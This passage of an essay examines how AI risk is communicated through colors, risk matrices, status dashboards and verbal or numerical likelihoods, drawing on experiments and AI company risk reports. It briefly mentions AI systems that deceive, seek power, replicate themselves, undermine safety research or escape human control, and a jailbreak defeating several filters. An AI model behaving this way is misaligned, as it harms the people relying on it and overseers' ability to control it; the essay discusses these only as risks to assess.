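In the second experiment, 142 students earned points by inflating balloons on a screen and lost a balloon's points if it burst. On average, they burst 5.74 of 15 red balloons and 6.13 of 15 blue ones. The effects in both experiments were small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence was weak. The second experiment's result was significant in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed the usual cutoff in a two-sided test.

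*Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 299 reports of experiments that varied color in tasks with an emotional element. It found no general benefit or harm to performance from any particular color, and most sets of studies included both positive and null results. No group of results was similar enough to average. Named colors are also hard to compare because a red and a blue may differ in lightness and saturation as well as hue.

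Printing a system card's headline in red would probably have little effect on a decision to release the model, but coloring a rating red could matter much more, because readers will assume that the color has a meaning.

### What the colors stand for in AI

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have used color to describe how AI development might go wrong. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, this would be a 45-degree line. Their "red lines" lie to the lower right, where capability is far ahead of safety and the outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible. The dangers include AI systems that replicate themselves, seek power, deceive people or help develop weapons.

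A "yellow line" serves as an early warning. A model below it needs only basic testing, while one beyond it needs more rigorous safety measures. This resembles the alert thresholds that AI companies set below their capability thresholds. It is somewhat unclear what the yellow line measures. Yang and colleagues define it by how close a model's capabilities are to a dangerous level, but a model's position on their chart also depends on its safety. Better safeguards could therefore move a model back across the line without making it any less capable.

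On a green-to-red scale, OpenAI's 2023 scorecard would have raised a similar question, because the same model could have been orange before safeguards and yellow after them. Under the current framework, red for Critical would describe only a model's capability. A reader who had learned the colors from the old scorecard might still assume that a red model's safeguards had failed.

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how strictly it regulates them. If its classes were colored from red down to green, red would mark illegal uses. Software that ranks job applicants would be orange, because the Act classes it as high-risk, even if the model inside it could not help anyone build a weapon or break into a network. General-purpose models such as Astra come under separate rules. A regulator comparing the three charts could see red used for a possible catastrophe, a capability and a ban.

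Green is probably the most misleading of these colors. In the emergency standard it means people don't need to do anything, and on signs it marks exits and first aid. On an AI chart it would often mean only that a model scored below a threshold. Coloring the fictional model green because it scored below 75% would be a mistake, since it can already do most of the hacking tasks and its developer is treating it as over the threshold. A neutral color with the words "below alert threshold" would be less likely to suggest that the model is safe.

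Gaps in an assessment need their own color. If someone turned the executive summary of Anthropic's September card into a colored chart and left cells blank where there was no risk level, many readers would take blank to mean "no problem". ISO's gray for missing information suits these cells, but it would suit an inconclusive test less well, because a test that can't separate strong models from weak ones still provides some information.

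The right color also depends on the audience. Under the emergency standard, a red badge on the page where OpenAI introduced Astra to ordinary users would have meant that they should protect themselves immediately, though most of them didn't need to do anything. Companies could avoid this by describing capability tiers in words and using red in public only when they are asking people to act. If they do color a tier, the key should show whether the color refers to capability, residual risk or required action.

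### Dark colors, pale colors and uncertainty

People tend to assume that a darker color stands for a larger quantity, which researchers call the dark-is-more bias. This bias can affect decisions even when the display gives the numbers. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) showed people maps of wildfire risk and asked whether they would evacuate. People chose to evacuate less often when the maps showed risk levels by transparency than by hue, even though a legend gave the probability for each color.

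*Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) describes three more experiments run to find out why. Each map had bands of orange in different shades, and an X marked the participant's house. Participants earned money for correct decisions, paid a small amount to evacuate and lost more if they stayed and the house burned. They would earn the most by evacuating whenever the chance of fire was 40% or higher.

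In the first experiment, 96 people saw maps where darker meant riskier and maps where lighter meant riskier. Without borders around the bands, they evacuated on 57% of trials when darker meant riskier and 63% when lighter did. The difference came mainly from the low-risk bands, which prompted more evacuations when they were dark. Adding borders almost eliminated the difference (60% and 61%), so some people may have had trouble telling the pale bands apart.

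Matzen then alternated light and dark bands, which made them easy to distinguish. Another 60 people took part, and half saw each arrangement of colors. They were more likely to evacuate from a dark band than from a light one with the same probability. On the maps with six bands, the difference was significant for every band except 55% to 70%. Some people were more cautious in a dark band than in a lighter one even when the lighter band had a higher probability. In a third experiment with 60 more people, a dark background reduced the effect but did not remove it.

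These were online games with small payments, and Matzen could not control the brightness of participants' screens. The orange scale also varied somewhat in hue. But the lightness of the bands influenced participants even though they had a legend, no time limit and a reason to be careful. Busy executives have less time and may not check the legend.

Matzen's participants read paler colors as lower probability. This matters because making a rating's color paler is a natural way to show that the rating is uncertain. If readers of AI charts do the same, they will think a pale red cell means less danger than a solid red one, when the assessors meant only that they were less sure. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behavior because it had become less certain, and a paler cell would have suggested that the risk had fallen. This is an inference, since nobody in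 these experiments had to interpret paleness as a sign of doubt, but it's a strong enough reason to avoid paleness until someone tests it.

Hatching, or stripes across a cell, would keep the original color visible. But dark stripes would make the cell darker and white ones would make it paler, so hatching might not avoid the bias. Many readers would also need a key to know that stripes mean uncertainty and not, for example, an unfinished safeguard.

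A separate mark is the safer choice for now because it leaves the color of the rating unchanged and works for color-blind readers and in black and white. For the fictional model, the developer could put "treated as over the threshold" in the cell and "about an 11% chance that it is over" next to it, using the estimate that allows for better elicitation. If staff need to respond quickly, the developer can color the threshold label. The probability should stay in plain black text so that color can't change how likely it seems.

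## Risk matrices and status dashboards

A risk matrix divides likelihood and impact into bands. Assessors place each risk in the cell where its two bands meet, and each cell usually has a priority, such as low, medium or high. A matrix suits residual risk better than a capability tier does because it shows both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But the bands discard information that a reader can't recover from the cell alone.

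### What the bands leave out

Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band from 1% to 5% and another from 5% to 25%, and two risks share an impact band of $10 million to $100 million. Risk A has a 4.9% chance of causing a $90 million loss, and Risk B has a 5.1% chance of causing an $11 million loss. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an expected loss of $4.4 million for A and $0.56 million for B. A's expected loss is nearly eight times as large, but B is in the higher cell because its likelihood is just above 5%.

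This can happen well away from the boundary too. Expected losses run from 0.1 to 5 units in the lower cell and from 0.5 to 25 in the higher one, so a risk with an expected loss of 2 could be in either. Two risks in the same cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of 50.

Better bands might help, but no scientific method exists for choosing them, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. Many practitioners use the ones in their company's guidelines.

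### Cox's results

The risk analyst Tony Cox generalized examples like this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%.

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need in order to be at least roughly reliable, in an argument that the blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) lays out for project managers. It assumes that risk equals probability times impact, and it has three conditions:

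- **Weak consistency:** every point in a red (top-priority) cell has a higher risk than every point in a green (bottom-priority) cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in probability and impact can't take a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent coloring:** equal risks get the same color. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox required it only for red and green.

These conditions leave designers almost no choice. If probability increases upward and impact increases to the right, the whole bottom row and the whole left column must be green. No cell in the second row from the bottom or the second column from the left can be red. A three-color, three-by-three matrix can therefore have only one red cell, in the top right corner, and a four-by-four matrix has exactly four. The remaining cells are yellow.

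The reason is that points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since impact must fall as probability rises to keep the risk the same. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through cells. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

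The green bottom row is the most awkward result for AI. If the lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 0.2%, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe must be green, along with a one-in-a-billion chance. Many people would refuse to call the 0.1% chance a low priority. They can reject Cox's assumption and give very large harms more weight than their expected loss, but then they need to explain what the colors represent.

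Risk matrices do worst when likely risks tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide both scales at 0.5 and be used to rate risks whose probability and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 gets a medium rating because its probability is above 0.5, though its expected loss is only 0.035. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 gets a low rating, though its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Likely AI risks probably also tend to be milder than unlikely ones, since minor misuse is common and catastrophe is so far hypothetical.

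Designers of risk matrices often break even the basic rules. JPT reports that most of the oil-industry papers in its review had inconsistently colored matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### Matrices as prompts for discussion

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms. They value matrices for starting workshop discussions and keeping them on track, and some consider the discussion more useful than the rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) also acknowledges that matrices are simple to use and that people turn to them when they have little or no data, which is the usual situation with AI catastrophes.

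Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight program, made a different objection in a comment on the blog post. Alleman argued that probability and impact are both distributions, so nobody should multiply them as if they were single numbers. The spaceflight program defined five levels for each axis in specific engineering terms, and a risk board used the matrix to plan work that would reduce each risk. Eight to Late agreed about the distributions but thought that projects with less at stake might need something quicker, and that Cox's rules apply to projects that simply multiply probability by impact.

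The defense is persuasive for the people in the room, who have heard the estimates and can correct a misleading cell, but much less so for a board member or regulator who receives the finished grid a week later.

### How lay readers use a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in the UK that tested whether people can use these grids. Participants saw hypothetical flood risks, labelled A and B, on matrices with five likelihood bands, each representing a likelihood roughly five times that of the band below. They answered 18 questions comparing the risks, such as which had the larger reduction in likelihood.

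In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short paragraph of text or one of three matrices. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with text averaged 7.2, not a significant difference. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right did significantly better than people with text, but still averaged only 7.75.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also tested the labels. Some participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The labels from 1 to 625 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. These labels almost gave away the answers to questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the benefit was still large when the researchers excluded those questions.

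Those averages include people who had only text. People given text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, about as high as those given the best matrix, so the numbers seem to have mattered more than the grid. However, the standard matrix beat text in this experiment on a broader score that included simpler questions, by 14.0 to 12.9 out of 24.

The participants were members of the public reading about floods, and each matrix contained only one or two risks, so the experiments don't show how an executive would read a crowded matrix of AI risks. The experiments also presented every likelihood as known, so participants never had to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that the new labels could make a rough assessment look precise. For example, labelling a catastrophe 625 on an impact axis implies that someone knows it is 625 times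 as bad as the mildest harm.

### Where AI appears on matrices

The leading AI companies mostly publish capability tiers, but the EU's code of practice also allows matrices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can express a risk under the code as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. One of the code's examples is a cell that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Another gives a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. Developers then compare these estimates with their own risk tiers, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, so an error in the cell can affect the decision.

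The numerical version is better. If a developer reports a 1–5% chance of a €10 million to €100 million loss, a regulator can calculate that the expected loss is between €100,000 and €5 million. Two developers could use "unlikely" and "high" for very different risks, which would then fall in the same cell. Ziosi and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to keep such estimates useful while showing the uncertainty and the many ways harm could occur.

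Britain's National Risk Register places national emergencies on a five-by-five matrix but leaves AI itself off. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register refers to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chronic risks do their damage over years, while the matrix is for acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* says the usual probability-based assessments work less well for chronic risks because they are so systemic and enduring.

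That reasoning suits gradual changes, such as growing dependence on AI, but an AI system could also escape control suddenly. Leaving AI off the matrix avoids a made-up probability, but readers then can't compare AI with a pandemic, and some may take its absence as reassurance. The government requires officials to consider how AI affects acute risks such as cyberattacks, so those cells already include part of the danger, but the matrix doesn't show how much.

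The new digital risks are the closest entries in the matrix to AI. One of them, "digital resilience failure", draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places it in the same cell as six other risks, including severe space weather, heavy snow and an outbreak of a new infectious disease. For what appears to be the same risk, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover three of the five bands on each axis, or nine cells, but the matrix shows the risk in only one.

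Likelihoods in the same cell may cover different periods. The government assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. Deliberate and accidental disruption of space services share a cell, but if each had a 10% likelihood over its assessment period, the yearly chance would be about 5% for deliberate disruption and about 2% for accidental disruption.

The register uses the same likelihood bands as Sutherland and colleagues and still numbers them 1 to 5, but it prints the percentages beside the numbers, which should help. Relabelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 would be a sensible improvement for lay readers. The case is weaker for risk professionals, the register's main audience, because participants who already knew matrices did comparatively well with the standard design. The impact axis should keep its current labels until the government can say how much worse each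 level is than the one below.

### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Suppose two assessors estimate the chance that a model will enable someone to damage critical infrastructure in the next year. One says 0.02% and the other says 20%, which is a thousand times higher. On the British scale, their estimates score 1 and 4. A company that wants a single cell has to combine them, and the answer depends on the method:

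| Method | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 10% | 4 |
| Average the two scores and round up | 1–5% | 3 |
| Take the geometric mean (the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together) | 0.6% | 2 |

Averaging the probabilities makes the most sense if the company weights both assessors equally and cares about expected loss. But the resulting cell looks the same as if both assessors had said 10%. The company could go straight to choosing safeguards if they had agreed, but when they disagree this much, finding out why may be the most useful thing it can do.

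A single assessor can run into the same problem. The developer of the fictional model estimates an 11% chance that the model is over its alert threshold. That figure is the chance that the model has an ability, not the chance of harm, so it doesn't belong on the likelihood axis. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 2% if the model is over the threshold and 0.1% if it is under. The overall chance is then about 0.3%, which scores 2. But the model would score 3 if it were over the threshold and 1 if it were under, so a score of 2 is wrong in either case.

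A matrix could show both possibilities as separate marks, each with its probability. Alternatively, a risk threshold could replace the cells. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. One assessor's estimate is far below that limit and the other's is double it, so the company would know that it must deal with the disagreement before deciding.

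### Status dashboards

Senior executives often see a dashboard instead of a matrix. A typical dashboard gives each piece of work a status of red, amber or green. Green usually means the work is on track, amber means it has problems the team expects to solve, and red means it needs help from senior management. The person in charge of the work normally chooses the status, sometimes using a preset rule, such as amber for anything two weeks late.

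An accurate project status can still mislead readers about an AI model's risk. A team that finishes its cybersecurity tests on time gets a green status, even if the tests showed that the model can break into hardened systems. A release dashboard should therefore have one row for the progress of the tests and another for their results.

Managers also have reasons to make their work look better than it is. *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) surveyed software project managers and estimated that they biased about 60% of their reports, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Software projects aren't safety assessments, so the rate could be quite different at an AI company. Still, an employee whose red rating would delay a launch has a reason to prefer amber. Small biases can add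 up as reports move through an organization. If managers at each of three levels softened 30% of the red ratings they received, only about a third would still be red when they reached the board.

Merging several ratings into one hides more information. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives conventional attacks on infrastructure a single place on the matrix, based on an average of several scenarios. The register discloses the averaging, but averages of scores can be badly wrong. Suppose one scenario has a 30% likelihood, which scores 5, and another has a 0.1% likelihood, which scores 1. The average score is 3, which means a likelihood of 1–5%, although the chance that at least one scenario happens is at least 30%.

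The right way to merge ratings depends on how the parts work together. For example, a system might have five safeguards, four of which fail 1% of the time and one of which fails half the time. If they guard separate routes and an attacker can try them all, the attacker has about a 52% chance of getting through, so the overall status should be red. If the attacker must defeat all five and their failures are independent, the chance is about 1 in 200 million. A dashboard would show four greens and a red in both cases. Independence is also an optimistic assumption for AI safeguards, because one jailbreak might defeat several filters at once.

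The *Corporate Risk Register* (2026) of Ireland's public auditor, the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General, maps the office's own risks instead of giving them one overall status. The July map shows how many risks fall in each cell after safeguards, and how each number has changed since the previous quarter. Three risks, one more than before, were in the cell for very significant damage that is more likely than not. This shows a board where the serious risks are, but a number can stay the same when one risk leaves a cell and another replaces it. The office also describes every high and medium risk individually. An AI company could do the same and say whether each risk moved because of a change in the model's abilities, its safeguards or the assessors' confidence.

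## Words, numbers and ranges for likelihood

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. The rating concerns models that deliberately do harm where they have powerful access, for example by undermining safety research or the decisions of a major government. To interpret the change, a reader needs to know how much risk each label stands for and why Anthropic changed the rating.

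### From "very low" to "low"

Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and would lean towards "medium". Without definitions, people can choose different labels for the same estimate, or the same label for estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

Anthropic has tried before to explain its verbal risk labels using other words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that would "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. This explains "very low" with another vague term, "significant". In a different assessment, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for" previous models,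 so "very low" covered at least two levels of risk.

Anthropic has also renamed the category, which it called "Sabotage" in February 2026, so the February and August ratings may not cover the same dangers.

Anthropic attributed the August change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low", so the change reflected less trust in those arguments. Senior staff argued on both sides of the decision.

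Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported a rating of "very low". One of the report's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source.

Anthropic also revised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters had not been running on platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. A reader who saw only the labels could not tell that this change corrected a mistake about safeguards, while the change for misalignment reflected a loss of confidence.

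METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

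This is only modest support for the rating. Reviewers who work from one document can find weak arguments in it but will rarely find facts it omits. It is also hard to know how much METR and Anthropic agree when "low" has no fixed meaning. The same is true of METR's November review of automated research, which again agreed that the risk was "low".

Press summaries kept the label but explained the reason for it less accurately. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the new rating accurately and cited the cybersecurity incidents, but left out Anthropic's remark that the arguments still supported "very low". Many readers probably concluded that the models had become more dangerous. The Next Web included the remark, then wrote that Anthropic had "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". Anthropic had given no number,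 and the incidents were new evidence, even if only about how far to trust the tests.

### Attempts to fix the meaning of words

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who worked on the government's intelligence estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, having assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

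Kent proposed five terms between impossibility and certainty, ranging from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points) through "probable" (75%, give or take about 12) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted because they thought numbers implied more exactness than the subject allowed.

Others later adopted similar scales. A US directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out seven bands, and British intelligence assessors have a "probability yardstick" with seven of their own. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, also has a scale, but its terms overlap. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, and "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10% within it. Each scale would describe the same chance like this, choosing the narrowest term that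 fits:

| Chance | Kent | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | No term | No term (scale starts at 1%) | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 6% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Falls between two bands | Very unlikely |
| 11% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
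| 70% | Probable | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The scales agree fairly well in the middle and poorly at the bottom, where AI companies need them most. The developer of the fictional model estimates an 11% chance that it is over the alert threshold. An American analyst would call this "very unlikely" and an IPCC author would call it "unlikely", yet the developer has good reason to treat the model as over the threshold. The 0.3% row is the estimated yearly chance of a severe attack from the previous section's example. The IPCC's term for it, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it would also apply to a one-in-a-billion chance. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several terms below 1%, perhaps with each band ten times as high as the one below.

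Vague words also become vaguer when combined in an argument. Anthropic breaks its misalignment risk into parts and, for each, considers how probable the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm would go unmitigated. It calls severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. None of the scales includes "somewhat likely", so we assume here that it means "likely".

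On the US scale, the misalignment would then have a probability of 5–20%, and mitigation would fail 20–45% of the time. Multiplying the low ends gives 1%, and the high ends give 9%. On the IPCC's scale, the same words give anything from 0 to 3.4%. Anthropic doesn't say that it follows either scale, so a reader who tries to check the argument has to supply the numbers. These figures also leave out how much harm would result.

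A company that wants to define "low" must also specify what it is measuring. Anthropic's rating is about expected harm, which combines likelihood and severity, while the intelligence and climate scales give the likelihood of a specific event. A percentage would have no clear meaning unless Anthropic also specified the event, its severity and the time period.

### How people read the words

Publishing a scale for likelihood terms doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. People's answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended and varied with their existing views about climate change. Access to the panel's conversion table made little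 difference, but putting the numerical range next to the term in the sentence helped.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) then repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official ones, and adding numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings. The consistency across languages makes the result unlikely to be a quirk of English.

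If readers treat AI reports the same way, they will often overestimate the chance of something a company calls "very unlikely". A company that leaves out a number to avoid alarming people may therefore alarm them more. The overestimate could be larger for severe outcomes. In *Communicating environmental risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people assigned higher probabilities to the same phrase when it described a more severe outcome.

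In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested where to show the numerical ranges for the US intelligence terms for likelihood. They assigned 924 people to one of four formats. One group saw the range in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second group could click to open the full table, a third could hold the mouse over a term to see its range, and the fourth had no guide. On average, 66% of answers matched the official meaning when the range was in the text, compared with 32% for the group with no guide. The clickable table and the pop-up box did not substantially improve the results.

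Some of the gain from the bracketed range may reflect copying, since the answer was on the screen. Even so, a third of the answers were wrong. If an AI company puts a glossary at the back of a 200-page system card, it will probably help very few people, so the number belongs in the sentence that gives the rating.

Words can also push people toward a decision, apart from the probability they convey. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, described a medical treatment to some people as having "some possibility" of helping and to others as "quite uncertain" to help. The two groups took these phrases to mean similar probabilities, but those who read "some possibility" were much more willing to recommend the treatment. "We cannot rule out a critical capability" and "a critical capability is unlikely" could likewise describe the same 10% chance, but the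 first is more likely to lead to precautions.

People who write risk reports may misjudge whether readers want words or numbers. In *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, Erev and Cohen (1990) found that people tended to prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the evidence behind that estimate is. We can put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence, and should change that estimate after seeing them fight.

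The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, running from "very low" to "very high". Report authors choose a level based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. In the 2007 report, confidence terms also had numerical meanings, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. That made it easy to mistake confidence for a second measure of likelihood. In their guidance for the next report, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) removed the numbers and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

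The US directive sensibly deals with the same confusion by forbidding analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily think that an attack is likely, when the analysts meant that they had little evidence for their estimate.

Anthropic reported a fall in confidence by raising a risk label. With separate scales for risk and confidence, it could have rated the overall risk "low", explained that its main argument still pointed to "very low", and stated its confidence in that argument before and after the incidents.

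"Low risk" needs a stated confidence level more than "high risk" does. A developer that rates a risk as high will usually take precautions even if the evidence is thin. A low rating is often a reason to proceed, so decision makers need to know whether it comes from thorough testing or from a lack of evidence either way.

### Whether numbers give false precision

A public argument broke out in September 2026 over an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that there was a more than 10% chance AI would kill all humans within a decade. CBS News reported the estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, called this kind of claim "wildly irresponsible". Gold argues that a probability implies expertise and evidence, but there are no past cases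 of AI extinction to study and no field with a record of predicting it. Journalists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title and take it for an expert measurement. Gold wants researchers to warn people by explaining what could go wrong, without giving a "made-up probability".

Gold is right that nobody can derive 10% from data the way an insurer derives the chance of a house fire. But Anthropic's "low" is also a judgment, and using a word instead of a number makes the guess harder to examine without making it better founded. Executives also need to compare the risk with a cutoff. Under the rule from the section on thresholds, a company should act when the probability exceeds a cutoff such as 5%, and nobody can tell whether "low" is above 5%.

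Hubinger also co-wrote the internal review of the 2025 pilot report, in which Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low". That judgment and Hubinger's 10% estimate could both be right, because the pilot report covered misaligned actions by models that Anthropic had already deployed, while Hubinger's estimate covered all AI over the next ten years. Giving a number helps here because it prompts people to ask what it is a probability of.

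There is good evidence that rounding probabilities to words can waste information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to categories like those in intelligence reports. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. However, these forecasters could learn from their mistakes because events soon settled their questions. Nobody can practice this way on AI catastrophes, and there is little reason to think that anyone can distinguish a 2% risk of one from a 3% risk.

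Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with likelihoods stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to critics' frequent worry that numbers make people overconfident and reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters.

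These results suggest that numbers are safer for the readers of a risk report than for its authors. A company can reduce the danger by giving a range and saying who produced it and from what evidence. Readers are much less likely to mistake "Between 0.1% and 3% a year, from four staff members' judgments" for a measurement than "1.2%". The false-precision objection is strongest against a single figure with decimals and no explanation.

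Numbers also help outsiders hold a company to its claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both a 0.1% risk and a 3% risk, so publishing probabilities of catastrophe wouldn't fix this. But a company could also publish probabilities for smaller events, such as the chance that testers will find a serious way around its filters within three months. After 50 such forecasts, outsiders could check whether the events it gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time.

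### Whether admitted uncertainty costs trust

Companies may also worry that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain they are. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw a numerical range around it, and others read a statement that the true value could be higher or lower.

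People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a numerical range or in words, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. One experiment was a replication with a national sample, and it was preregistered, so the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. Another took place in a real article on the BBC News website. Words probably reduced trust more because readers told only that "there is some uncertainty" have to imagine how wrong the figure might be, whereas a range shows them.

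The type of uncertainty also matters. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects. This is a problem for AI companies, whose uncertainty often takes the form of disagreement.

Telling people that evidence is weak can also reduce trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. Those told that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than those told nothing about its quality, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those told that the quality was "high"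 responded much like those told nothing, which suggests that readers assume evidence is good unless told otherwise.

Saying that the evidence is weak can reduce trust, but leaving this out can mislead readers. If an AI company publishes "low risk" without a confidence level, many readers will probably assume that it has good evidence. A fall in trust is an appropriate response to learning that the evidence is weak, and a company shouldn't try to avoid it.

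The trust experiments differ from AI reports in two ways. They mostly used narrow ranges, while estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of a thousand. Readers might see a range from 0.02% to 20% as an admission that nobody knows anything. The source in the experiments also usually had nothing to sell. When an AI company admits uncertainty about its own product, some people may find it honest and others may suspect an excuse. The results are encouraging enough to make numerical ranges the default, but someone should test such ranges with an AI company as the source.

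### Belief and plausibility

A probability, even with a range, doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. CSET proposes that analysts report two other quantities for AI risks, both from Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

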